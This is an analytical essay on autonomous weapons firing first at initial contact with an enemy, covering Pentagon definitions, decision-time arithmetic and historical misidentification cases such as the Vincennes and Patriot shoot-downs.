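# Autonomous Weapons That Fire First: Speed of Engagement and Meaningful Human Control

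## What it means for a machine to make first contact

Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. Such weapons predate most of the debate about them. Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and destroys them, arguably met this definition in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

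A newer plan is to send uncrewed machines ahead of an advancing force, so that they meet the enemy before any soldier does. Some of these machines carry weapons, and some of those weapons can fire without waiting for a person. An engagement could then begin before any commander knows who is out there or what they are doing. Some military planners argue that future combat will move too fast to wait for a commander.

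### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the use of force against one particular target, from the choice of that target to the weapon's effect. Suppose an uncrewed ground vehicle with a thermal camera and a machine gun is driving two kilometers ahead of an infantry company. The sequence runs like this:

1. Detect: the camera registers something warm at the edge of a wood.
2. Classify: software, or a person watching the video, works out what it is (an armored car, a tractor, a cow) and, if it is an armored car, whose.
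3. Decide: a person or a program settles whether to use force on it, now, with this weapon.
4. Fire.
5. Assess: someone checks what the shot did and whether to take another.

Strictly speaking, the first two steps come before the engagement, since nobody has chosen a target yet. But a mistake in either step carries through to the shot.

Soldiers often describe the same events with the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, which the US Air Force fighter pilot John Boyd worked out to explain why some pilots win dogfights. Observing corresponds to detection and acting to firing, and assessment is simply the next round of observing. Orienting is the awkward one. Classification produces a label, such as "enemy armored car". Orientation means fitting the label into everything else that matters: the car is driving away, say, or a ceasefire began an hour ago. A program can get the label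 right and the engagement can still be a disaster. (Boyd's cycle is also where armies get the claim that the faster side wins, which has difficulties of its own.)

Even a well-judged shot must be authorized under the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when, where and against whom they may use force. The American standing rules use two main terms, hostile act and hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces or against people and property they protect. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack, and a commander who judges that another force has it may fire first. A hostile act has already happened and leaves traces, but to judge hostile intent a commander must predict what other people will do in the next few minutes from indirect evidence, such as a course, a closing speed or a radar that switches to the mode that guides missiles.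 In a war, the proper authority can also declare an enemy force hostile. Soldiers may then attack that force on sight, whatever it is doing, except for members who are surrendering or out of the fight.

### Where the person stands

Three phrases describe a person's role in an engagement. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system engages unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or stops the engagement. Just Security roughly matches the first to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and the second to "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons.

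A weapon with a person on the loop is an autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense treats operator-supervised systems as a subclass of autonomous ones, which makes sense because the weapon will still pick a target and attack it if the supervisor is distracted or cut off.

A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Because the operator can select a group, a single choice, such as selecting a formation of eight tanks, could lead to eight engagements.

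These categories help separate the autonomous weapon from three things that people often confuse with it. The easiest to distinguish is the remotely piloted drone. A person flies it, watches its video and releases its weapon, whether from the next field or another continent. Most drones in Ukraine still depend on an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts the number of people needed to hit a target with one small drone at three to six, including the commander who decides to engage.

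Some drones home in on a target that a person has chosen. In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine flew quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia. Operators picked the final targets on their screens, and after that the drones' onboard computer vision could complete the attack if the radio link dropped. Whether such a drone counts as autonomous depends on how specific the person's choice was. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a particular formation of enemy tanks is specific enough, but a particular model of tank is not. A drone flying to the tank its operator is looking at is therefore semi-autonomous. The same drone, with the same hardware, would be autonomous if it were ordered to find and hit any tank of that model within five kilometers.

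Just Security gives a good example of a case in between. A brigade launches a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt them one at a time. If they do, software is working out which tanks belonged to the original group, and little of the operator's choice remains. The directive requires a system to stop or check with an operator when it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended. That doesn't settle the question, because tanks hiding in the next wood may be within both limits.

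The last of the three is software that recommends targets. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System brings together intelligence and supports targeting, but a person still has to order the shot. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that can both select targets and direct weapons onto them without human intervention. That seems a fair reading of "select and engage", and it matters for first contact because the program that orders the shot may be far from the machine that meets the enemy. CSIS would also put any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill under the directive. That would include programs that only recommend targets, which should be kept distinct from programs that can order a shot.

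None of this can be determined from a machine's specifications alone. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can run a whole mission by itself, and has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts a person in the loop. Conversely, the maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone describes it as a weapon that a human operator directs, while a 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against retreating forces with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had chosen its own targets, which the manufacturer disputes. Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence identified in 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack targets alone. CSIS writes in one place that nobody has fielded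 true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The V2U is best treated as a probable case whose details remain unconfirmed.

### Three senses of first contact

"First contact" can mean that the machine is the first to see the enemy, the first to be shot at, or the first to shoot, but officers talk about it as if it were one event.

In the first sense, the machine is a scout. It produces information, and a person who receives bad information can still doubt it, check it or wait. In the second sense, the machine is a target. The other side decided to use force, and the immediate loss is a piece of equipment. This can be politically serious, but it usually leaves people some time to think. When Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft in June 2019, President Trump had most of a day to consider a response, and he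 approved strikes and then called them off.

Only the third sense raises the problem of control, and then only if no person made the choice. If a soldier fires the first shot of a battle from a remotely piloted vehicle, that is an ordinary human decision made at a distance. The troubling case is autonomous first contact, a first encounter with an opposing force in which an autonomous system, not a person, decides whether to fire. "Decides" is shorthand here for applying rules that somebody wrote or a model that somebody trained. The shot may kill people, nobody can take it back, and the system may fire it before any person has thought about that particular target.

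Scouts and decoys can cause harm even when nobody intends them to shoot, because each of the first two kinds of first contact can lead to the third.

An uncrewed scout far ahead of its own side is likely to lose its radio link to jamming or terrain. CSIS calls dependence on such a link the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. Without the link, a scout that finds the enemy can't report it. If the scout is armed, its owners have an obvious reason to let it fire on the enemy without human approval, and allowing this may only require changing a software setting.

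An army that sends expensive uncrewed vehicles forward to draw fire will want them to survive, which gives it a reason to let them shoot in self-defense. The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The exemption applies only if an operator can step in and the targets are equipment ("materiel"), though equipment can have a crew inside. The parallel exemption for defending bases and crewed vehicles covers only the interception of "time-critical or saturation attacks", but the one for uncrewed vehicles has no such condition.

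A machine designed only to return fire can still shoot first if it mistakenly detects an attack. If a vehicle's sensors register a backfiring truck or a stray round as an attack and the vehicle fires in response, it has fired the first shot of the encounter, but its own record will show a response to a hostile act.

### The first shot of a battle and the first shot of a war

The consequences of the first shot depend on whether the two sides are already fighting. In an existing war, one side fires first in every skirmish, but the political decision to fight has already been made. If the enemy force has been declared hostile, the remaining questions are largely whether the target belongs to that force, whether it is lawful to attack, and who else is near it. Those questions are hard, and civilians die when the answers are wrong. But a mistaken shot at an enemy tank doesn't start a war between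 the two countries, because they are already at war.

The same machine would face a different task in a disputed strait where two navies shadow each other in peacetime and neither has declared the other hostile. Recognizing the other side's ships, which was most of the task in wartime, matters little here because everyone knows whose they are. Permission to fire depends on a hostile act or hostile intent, so the software would have to judge whether an approaching boat is attacking, bluffing or badly steered, and an error could start a war that no government chose.

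American commanders have the right and the duty to defend their own units, even in peacetime, so the decision to fire first does not rest entirely with the president. A fairly junior officer may have to judge hostile intent in a couple of minutes. The machine should therefore be compared with that officer, who at least knows that firing could end the peace.

### From the robotic vanguard to Project Agincourt

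The US Army's version of the idea goes back at least to March 2016, when Bob Sadowski, the chief roboticist at the Army's vehicle research center, proposed a "robotic vanguard" for maneuver units. His talk, as reported in the Army news article *Robots* (Vergun, 2016), covered all three senses of first contact. The robot would be a "bullet catcher" and would show where the enemy was firing from. Sadowski also observed that a convoy that replaced 16 drivers with 16 driverless vehicles would lose the drivers' 16 rifles, so the Army would need to consider arming the vehicles. His proposal shows how quickly a plan to spare soldiers can lead to armed machines, although it kept a soldier in control of firing as a "remote triggerman".

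AFCEA's *Army of Robots* reports that at the Army's main annual conference in the autumn of 2023, Major General Curtis Buzzard listed the use of machines at first contact among the priorities for keeping soldiers safer. Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman was more guarded, saying that the machines were best suited to surveillance and defense and that attack might be beyond them for now. The U.S. Army's *Army Advances Human-Machine Integration Tests to Enhance, Fight With Combat Units* (2024) gives "no blood for first contact" as the goal of the Secretary of the Army. In the same article, a general names suppression of the enemy among the tasks for mixed units of soldiers and robots. Suppression goes beyond scouting, because it means shooting at people so that they keep their heads down.

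In March 2025 the Army said it would field its first platoons of this kind by 2027, one version for armored units and one for infantry. Lieutenant Colonel Jonathan Judy, who worked on the program, told an audience in Alabama that the Army wanted "machines, not soldiers" to make first contact and wanted to push its line of robots as far forward as it could (The Washington Times, 2025).

In a speech on September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the forces. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that a one-year effort called Project Agincourt will prepare for the command, under Owen West, the head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. The name recalls the 1415 battle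 in which English longbows beat a larger, heavily armored French army. Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each of the services will set up its own component of the command.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a November 30 memo, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7 and to have the command working at a basic level by October 1, 2027. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs a statute, but a legal guide in the National Law Review holds that the president can create the command under existing law, though the Senate would have to confirm its commander and the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. A Senate bill would authorize a similar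 body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, but in mid-November Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) listed that provision among the unresolved differences with the House. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the command in the annual defense bill as shaky.

None of these plans, in its public form, gives a machine authority to fire on its own. Sadowski's vanguard included a human triggerman. The mixed platoons put machines in front, but the Army's public descriptions do not specify who orders the shooting. The new command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which concerns supply rather than use. The Army guidance of October 1, which the National Law Review summarizes, comes closest to an exception.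 It calls for faster fielding, by fiscal year 2028, of a list of systems that begins with "autonomous fires". "Fires" is the military word for the use of artillery, rockets and similar weapons. The guidance orders the fielding of this equipment, but permission to use it without a person's approval would have to come from the rules of engagement and from directive 3000.09. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and no new text appears to have come out by early December.

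The Pentagon might eventually permit AI to initiate actions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The revision anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put a person on the loop rather than in the loop, as is current practice. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the revision, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine concerns the future. A drone like the Altius can already run the whole mission, so letting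 it initiate actions under human monitoring would take a change of procedure and perhaps no new engineering.

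## How many seconds an engagement leaves for a decision

The forecast in the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, that war may become fast enough to require completely autonomous systems, depends partly on arithmetic. An approaching target takes a certain time to arrive. Sensors, software, radios and the weapon itself each use up part of that time, and a person gets whatever remains. This remainder is the decision time:

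> decision time = (detection range − latest hit range) ÷ closing speed − classification − link − weapon flight

The latest hit range is the distance by which the shot must strike, because a target that gets any closer could do its damage even if hit. The total time available is the distance between the detection range and the latest hit range, divided by the closing speed. The time left for a decision is what remains after subtracting the time for classification, for the link (sending the picture to a person and the order back to the weapon), and for the weapon's flight to the target. If the result is negative, nobody who waits for detection can approve the shot in time.

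The result is a maximum. It assumes that someone is already at the screen and starts thinking the moment the picture appears.

### Two patrol boats

Suppose two rival states at peace each send an armed, uncrewed patrol boat into a strait they both claim. The boats head straight for each other, each at about 40 knots, so the gap closes at about 41 meters per second. They detect each other at 5 km, and each side wants to be able to stop the other's boat before it comes within 1 km.

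The 4 km in between take just under 98 seconds. Say that classification needs 20 seconds, the link another 20, and the weapon 15 seconds to arrive. That leaves a little over 42 seconds for a person ashore to decide whether to fire the first shot between two countries that are not at war. (Whether anyone can make sense of such a scene in 42 seconds is a separate question.)

Small changes to the encounter move this number a long way:

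| Change | Whole seconds left for a person |
|---|---|
| None | 42 |
| One boat stops, which halves the closing speed | 140 |
| The boats detect each other at 8 km | 115 |
| The link takes 2 seconds | 60 |
| Jamming slows the link to 65 seconds | none |

Halving the speed more than triples the decision time, because the 55 seconds of delay stay the same and the person gets all the extra time. At higher speeds, the same delay leaves less time to decide, and at a closing speed of about 73 meters per second, which is slow for an aircraft, it leaves none.

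Most of the link's 20 seconds would go on compressing video for a narrow channel, alerting an operator and sending the order back down the chain, since a radio signal takes only about half a second to go out through a high-orbit satellite and come back. An organization can shorten those steps, but it can't do much about the 15 seconds of weapon flight without buying a different weapon.

### What existing defenses allow

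Some engagements leave no time for a person to decide. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 meters away at about 300 meters per second arrives in a third of a second, and most people need more than half that time just to press a button when a light flashes. Armored vehicles therefore carry active protection systems, which detect an incoming rocket or missile and shoot at it just before it hits. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists 17 models. All are designed to detect and fire without human input, although a crew inside the vehicle can switch the system off.

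Even a fast computer may be too slow for active protection systems. SIPRI takes its reaction times from Feickert's 2016 report for the US Congress, *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts*. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 meters away, while a system that reacts in half a millisecond can stop one launched from 10 meters. As of 2017, the United States had pioneered this technology but had never formally fielded it. The US Army has since turned to Israel's Trophy system for its Abrams tanks, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army relies on radar, counter-fire, and signal processing for active protection*.

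A ship's crew has longer to decide. A missile skimming a few meters above the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is about 25 km from a radar mounted 15 meters up. If the ship must hit it at least 2 km away, the missile has 23 km to cover, which takes 77 seconds at 300 meters per second and 26 seconds at 900. SIPRI gives 6 seconds from detection to launch for Rapier, a now-retired British missile system. If the ship's system also takes 6 seconds and the interceptor flies for 10, the crew has about a minute to decide against the slow missile and less than ten seconds against the fast one.

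Even a relatively slow missile can leave a crew only seconds to decide. In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile got within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx, an automated close-range gun, shot it down. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 km/h, so this one was about five seconds from the ship. American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, officials said in a CNN story that Style Magazine ran as *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. At that speed, eight miles leaves about 42 seconds. In a single attack, a crew may have time to decide whether to use its outer defenses but not its inner ones.

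The inner layer can work without a person because it needs only a few simple checks. The Phalanx computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its path leads to the ship, and whether its speed falls within set limits. A missile that passes these tests is almost certainly attacking. A patrol boat could also pass the first two, but only because its helmsman is steering badly. A land version of the gun, Centurion, protects bases from rockets and shells. A rocket at 300 meters per second would cross the last 2 km in under seven seconds. Centurion fires only at projectiles in the air, while the naval gun can also fire at small fast boats. SIPRI attributes the difference to the greater danger of hitting the wrong thing on land.

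SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defenses. The Washington think tank CNAS (2015) counted at least 30 countries with weapons that have supervised autonomous modes, for attacks too sudden for a person to control each shot. But most navies and armies do not leave the fastest setting on for every threat. The Aegis combat system on American warships has a fully automatic mode, which SIPRI says is reserved for self-defense against anti-ship cruise missiles. Task & Purpose reports that the crew of USS Carney, an Aegis destroyer, had "literal seconds" to detect a missile and decide how to engage it.

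Patriot, the US Army's longer-range air defense system, has a semi-automatic mode, with a person in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a person on the loop. Hawley (2017), who worked on the system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, writes in *Patriot Wars* that ballistic missiles, unlike aircraft, leave too little time for a person to take direct part in each engagement. Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and more crowded skies, where misidentifying an object is much more likely.

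In March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait as it returned from Iraq, killing both men aboard. The crew mistook the jet for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal puts it at less than a minute. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to set a five-second minimum for such decisions, put the window at under ten seconds and cited Hawley, but Hawley gives no such figure. The difference matters because a ten-second window would mean the engagement was too fast for human judgment, while a minute leaves room for other explanations.

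### Interceptors in orbit

On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered a national missile defense, soon renamed Golden Dome, that would include weapons in orbit to hit enemy missiles during the boost phase, while their engines are still burning. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, quote the order and argue that the system would be expensive, brittle and easy to get around. A large part of the problem is the short time available to intercept a missile. A solid-fuel intercontinental missile typically burns for about 170 seconds, according to *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk given to the American Physical Society in April 2026, and missiles from America's likely adversaries could reach US cities without burning for that long.

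Within that time, sensors must detect the launch and work out the missile's path, a person or machine must decide, and an interceptor must fly there. Every second spent deciding shortens the interceptor's reach. An interceptor that averages 4 km per second and has 100 seconds to fly can reach a missile 400 km away. If a person takes 30 of those seconds to decide, the reach drops to 280 km. The area it covers falls by half, so the defender needs roughly twice as many satellites. That is a large increase, because keeping two interceptors within reach of a single missile already takes several thousand satellites, according to the estimate in Defense One (2026). The estimate assumes a burn of three minutes, and an opponent who builds faster-burning missiles can push the number higher.

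*Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem*, published by defensehub, summarizes a study by the physicist David Wright that got a harsher result for one proposed layout of 2,000 satellites. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision made boost-phase interception impossible at the acceleration Wright assumed. Intercepting slightly later required satellites of 10,900 kg each.

The Space Force's call for designs, Space Systems Command's *Space-Based Interceptors for Boost-Phase Missile Defense in the Endo-Atmospheric Region* (2025), cites "compressed decision timelines". In Sherman's *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (2025), Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, says the timelines require command systems that decide without human input.

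Hawley quotes a US statute from the 1980s that barred federal agencies from developing boost-phase defenses able to open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". If that provision still applies, Porter's system would violate it when firing at missiles in the boost phase, unless an order given before the launch counted as the human decision. A human should make this decision because a rocket carrying a satellite climbs on a bright plume, as a missile does, and shooting one down by mistake would be an attack on another country's spacecraft.

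None of this hardware is in service. *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome* reports contracts with 12 companies and a first demonstration planned for 2028. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the companies have finished designs and component tests and will build prototypes next. The Pentagon has not yet decided on production.

### Many targets at once

The calculations so far have each involved a single target. A defender may have plenty of time to review any one drone but too few operators to review them all. If 40 drones arrive within a minute and each needs 10 seconds of review, the reviews take 400 seconds in total, so the defender needs at least seven operators to finish them within that minute.

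Seven operators are enough only if the drones arrive evenly, with no gaps between reviews and no two operators looking at the same drone. If all 40 drones appear together and each leaves only 20 seconds for a decision, one operator can review two of them, so the defender needs 20 operators.

Whether a person has time to review each target depends more on how closely together the targets arrive than on their total number. Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukraine in October 2025, by CSIS's count. At 10 seconds each, one person could have reviewed the entire month's drones in under 15 hours. The Carney dealt with 12 drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours, an average of one every 43 minutes, so its crew was limited far more by the time available for each target than by a lack of staff. But Hawley, who is generally wary of automation, accepts that large numbers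 of ballistic missiles arriving together could overwhelm operators who tried to approve each shot, or who supervised the system too closely to let it work.

On the attacking side, flying the drones takes most of the labor. At three to six people per small drone, a strike by 40 at once would take 120 to 240 people. Approving the targets within a minute would take seven, at 10 seconds per approval. An army could automate the flying, save nearly all of that labor and still have a person approve every target, provided that 10 seconds is enough for a real decision. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official whom Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes, has similarly argued that people don't need to steer a weapon to remain in charge of authorizing its targets, and that for many uses human authorization adds little delay.

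### Limits that somebody chose

A defender can't change the missile's speed or the Earth's curvature, or eliminate the interceptor's flight time. But the distance at which radar can detect a sea-skimming missile depends on the radar's height. A radar on an aircraft at 1,000 meters can detect the missile at about 140 km, which increases the time for the slower missile from 77 seconds to more than seven and a half minutes. A navy might do without the aircraft because it costs money, needs a crew or a link of its own, and can't always be there. These are budget and planning reasons, and the missile's speed is the same with or without the aircraft.

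Much of the deadline facing the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado came from choices people had made. FlightGlobal puts the shoot-down 25 km from the battery. If the jet was flying at about 230 meters per second as it descended (an assumption, but an ordinary speed), it was still more than a minute and a half from the battery when the missile struck it. The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry found that if this crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The alarm also came partly from a choice to use criteria for anti-radiation missiles that covered the many types available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

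The time available for a decision also depends on who has the authority to fire. After a second friendly-fire shoot-down in the same war, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defense. Each shot now needed approval from an Air Force controller. Communicating with the controller added a long delay to every engagement, and Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for this to be practical. The rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. A person nearer the weapon might have had time to decide, but would also have known less about what else was in the sky.

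In the strait, the 1 km line is a choice. A warship's crew has good reason to stop an attacker well short of the hull, because their lives are at risk. The patrol boat has nobody aboard, so its owners could move the line in to 500 meters and gain 12 seconds, or accept that they may sometimes lose a boat. The opponent can reduce the time available by sending faster boats or by hiding behind an island until the range is short.

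### When there is no link

If the two boats instead drift toward each other at 2 meters per second each, they take almost 17 minutes to close the 4 km, and more than 15 minutes remain for a decision after the same delays. But if a jammer has cut the link, no person can use that time. Even an alert, well-trained operator ashore with no other tasks cannot see the other boat or send an order.

When an armed scout loses its radio link far ahead of its own side, the argument for letting it fire rests on the lost link, not on reaction times. Jamming can break the link, but so can distance or the curvature of the Earth, as CSIS notes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants people kept in these decisions, calls lost communications the strongest operational case for removing people. It adds that unintended engagements are also most dangerous in this situation, because nobody can call the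 machine back. With a fast weapon, by contrast, a supervisor who is too late to stop the first shot may still be able to prevent the second.

The remedies differ too. A taller radar mast or a slower approach doesn't help an operator whose screen is blank, but relay aircraft, backup radios or a crewed boat within sight might. The two problems overlap when jamming slows a link without cutting it. In the original encounter, an extra 43 seconds of delay would use up all the decision time, so an opponent wouldn't need to block the radio completely.

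A lost link can also cut people off from information while leaving them in charge of the weapon. The inquiry called the Patriot battery that hit the Tornado "autonomous", meaning that it was working apart from its headquarters, though people still launched the missile. Much of the battery's communications equipment was on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighboring unit. They lacked the wider air picture, and the inquiry thought the missing connections might also explain why they lacked one set of codes for recognizing friendly aircraft. It listed this isolation as a contributing cause separate from the training to fire early. More time would have helped with the effects of that training, but to overcome their isolation the crew needed someone to tell them that a British jet was returning.

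The people who program a machine decide what it does when its link fails. Published details of Trophy suggest that on an uncrewed vehicle it shuts down if it loses contact with the operator, SIPRI reports, even though it has less time to react than almost any other weapon. A patrol boat could likewise stop, return home or keep tracking without firing. If its owners instead let it fire freely whenever the link drops, an opponent who jams the link would let the boat fire first without human approval, perhaps without knowing it.

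## What a commander must understand before the first shot

If one of the two patrol boats in the strait stops, the operator ashore has 140 seconds to decide instead of 42. The extra time helps only if the operator can work out why the boat stopped. It may have broken down, its owners may be backing off, or it may be holding still to aim. To tell which, the operator needs a tactical picture, which means understanding who is present, what they are doing and what they will do next.

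Naval officers also use "tactical picture" for the symbols on their screens. This usage obscures the fact that a commander can misunderstand the situation even when the screen shows it accurately.

### Three levels of understanding

In 1995 Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, set out what is now the standard account of this kind of understanding. She called it situation awareness and divided it into three levels. Perception means noticing the facts that matter, such as a radar contact's height and speed. Comprehension means working out what those facts mean, for example that a contact climbing steadily along an air route is probably an airliner. Projection means forecasting what comes next, for example that the airliner will pass overhead and be gone in four minutes.

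An error at one of these levels can cause errors at the levels above it. A crew that misreads a height may conclude that an aircraft is diving, and then that it is about to attack. Projection can also fail when the lower levels are correct. Judging hostile intent is a form of projection, and a commander may know that an aircraft is an enemy fighter, and know its exact height and speed, without knowing whether it will attack.

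More data doesn't necessarily improve a commander's understanding, because someone has to notice the one number that doesn't fit, and that gets harder as the amount of data grows. More time may not help either, since people who are already sure have little reason to use it to look for evidence that they are wrong.

### Inferring intent from movement

At first contact with a boat or aircraft, the commander may not know whose it is and has no record of how it usually behaves. A sentry who has watched the same fishing boats leave harbor every morning for a month will notice the one that turns the wrong way, but a commander without that history must judge intent from movements that often have innocent explanations. An aircraft may fly toward a ship because the ship lies under its route, and its pilot may not answer a radio warning because the radio is on another channel.

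A cue such as ignoring a warning is informative only to the extent that attackers produce it more often than others do. Suppose that one in every hundred aircraft approaching a ship is attacking, and that attackers are three times as likely as the others to ignore a warning. Then only about 3 percent of the aircraft that ignore the warning are attackers. If there are five separate cues of the same strength, 71 percent of the aircraft that show all five are attackers.

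That calculation is valid only if the cues are independent, and in a crowded control room they often aren't. If one operator calls a contact a fighter and four colleagues then use that label to interpret its speed, course, height and silence, the ship may have little more than one cue. After hearing five reports, the captain will feel 71 percent sure when the evidence supports only 3 percent.

Investigators have studied four mistaken shootings closely enough to compare what the equipment displayed with what the crew believed:

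| Aircraft | Time to decide | What the system showed | What the crew believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | About 3 min 40 s | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A fighter descending to attack | An airliner on a normal climb |
| British Tornado, 2003 | About 1 min | An anti-radiation missile | The same | A jet returning to base |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | 43 s | Probably a target coming from the direction of Iraq | A cruise missile | An airliner leaving Tehran |
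| US Super Hornet, 2024 | Unclear | An unknown aircraft | An anti-ship missile | A jet about to land on its carrier |

### Good data and a wrong picture

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later two missiles from the ship hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

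The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. The gunboats took up most of his attention in that time. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear threw books and loose equipment around the control room. General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region and reviewed the findings, thought the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

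The mistake began with a transponder, which answers a radio query with an identifying code. Flight 655 sent a code in the mode that civilian aircraft use. An operator on the Vincennes queried the plane as it left the runway, but the ship's equipment did not follow a moving aircraft unless someone adjusted it by hand, so for almost 90 seconds it kept querying the area around the airport. It picked up a military code, possibly from a parked aircraft. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the operator announced a possible F-14. Soon afterward an officer jumped up and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the fighter label stayed on the screen.

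In the last minute before launch, a petty officer repeatedly reported, and finally shouted, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The ship's data tapes show that it climbed the whole time. The petty officer's own display must have shown this too. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. The captain's main adviser on air defense had the correct height on the console in front of him but didn't check it. The large screens that the captain relied on could not display height.

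Even the crew's memories are unreliable evidence of what they saw. Several remembered the aircraft being at about 7,800 feet at or before the missile launch. The tapes show it at that height 33 seconds after the missile struck, when it was falling into the sea.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports of descent mattered. Crist thought the last one may have been pivotal, in which case a better display might have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. If so, the captain would have had to guess at intent even if every reading had been correct.

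The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain correctly judged it harmless. His reasons included the aircraft's distance from his ship's path, the absence of fighter radar signals, the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships, and precedent. Most of these reasons would have held even if the aircraft had been an F-14. But his judgment was easier than the Vincennes captain's because the aircraft was not flying toward the Sides and the Sides was not in a gunfight.

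Past encounters could mislead a crew as well as help it. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and two were to airliners. Crews could reasonably have learned that an aircraft suspicious enough to challenge was almost never an airliner. But the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had come in February, so none of the 125 challenges had been followed by a confirmed attack. On an ordinary day, then, correctly identifying an aircraft as an Iranian fighter would have been weak evidence of an attack. The gunfight made that evidence stronger, since Iranian jets had flown during a sea battle in April.

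The captain also knew the danger of waiting. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. Afterward, the United States had clarified its rules to stress that captains did not have to be shot at before responding.

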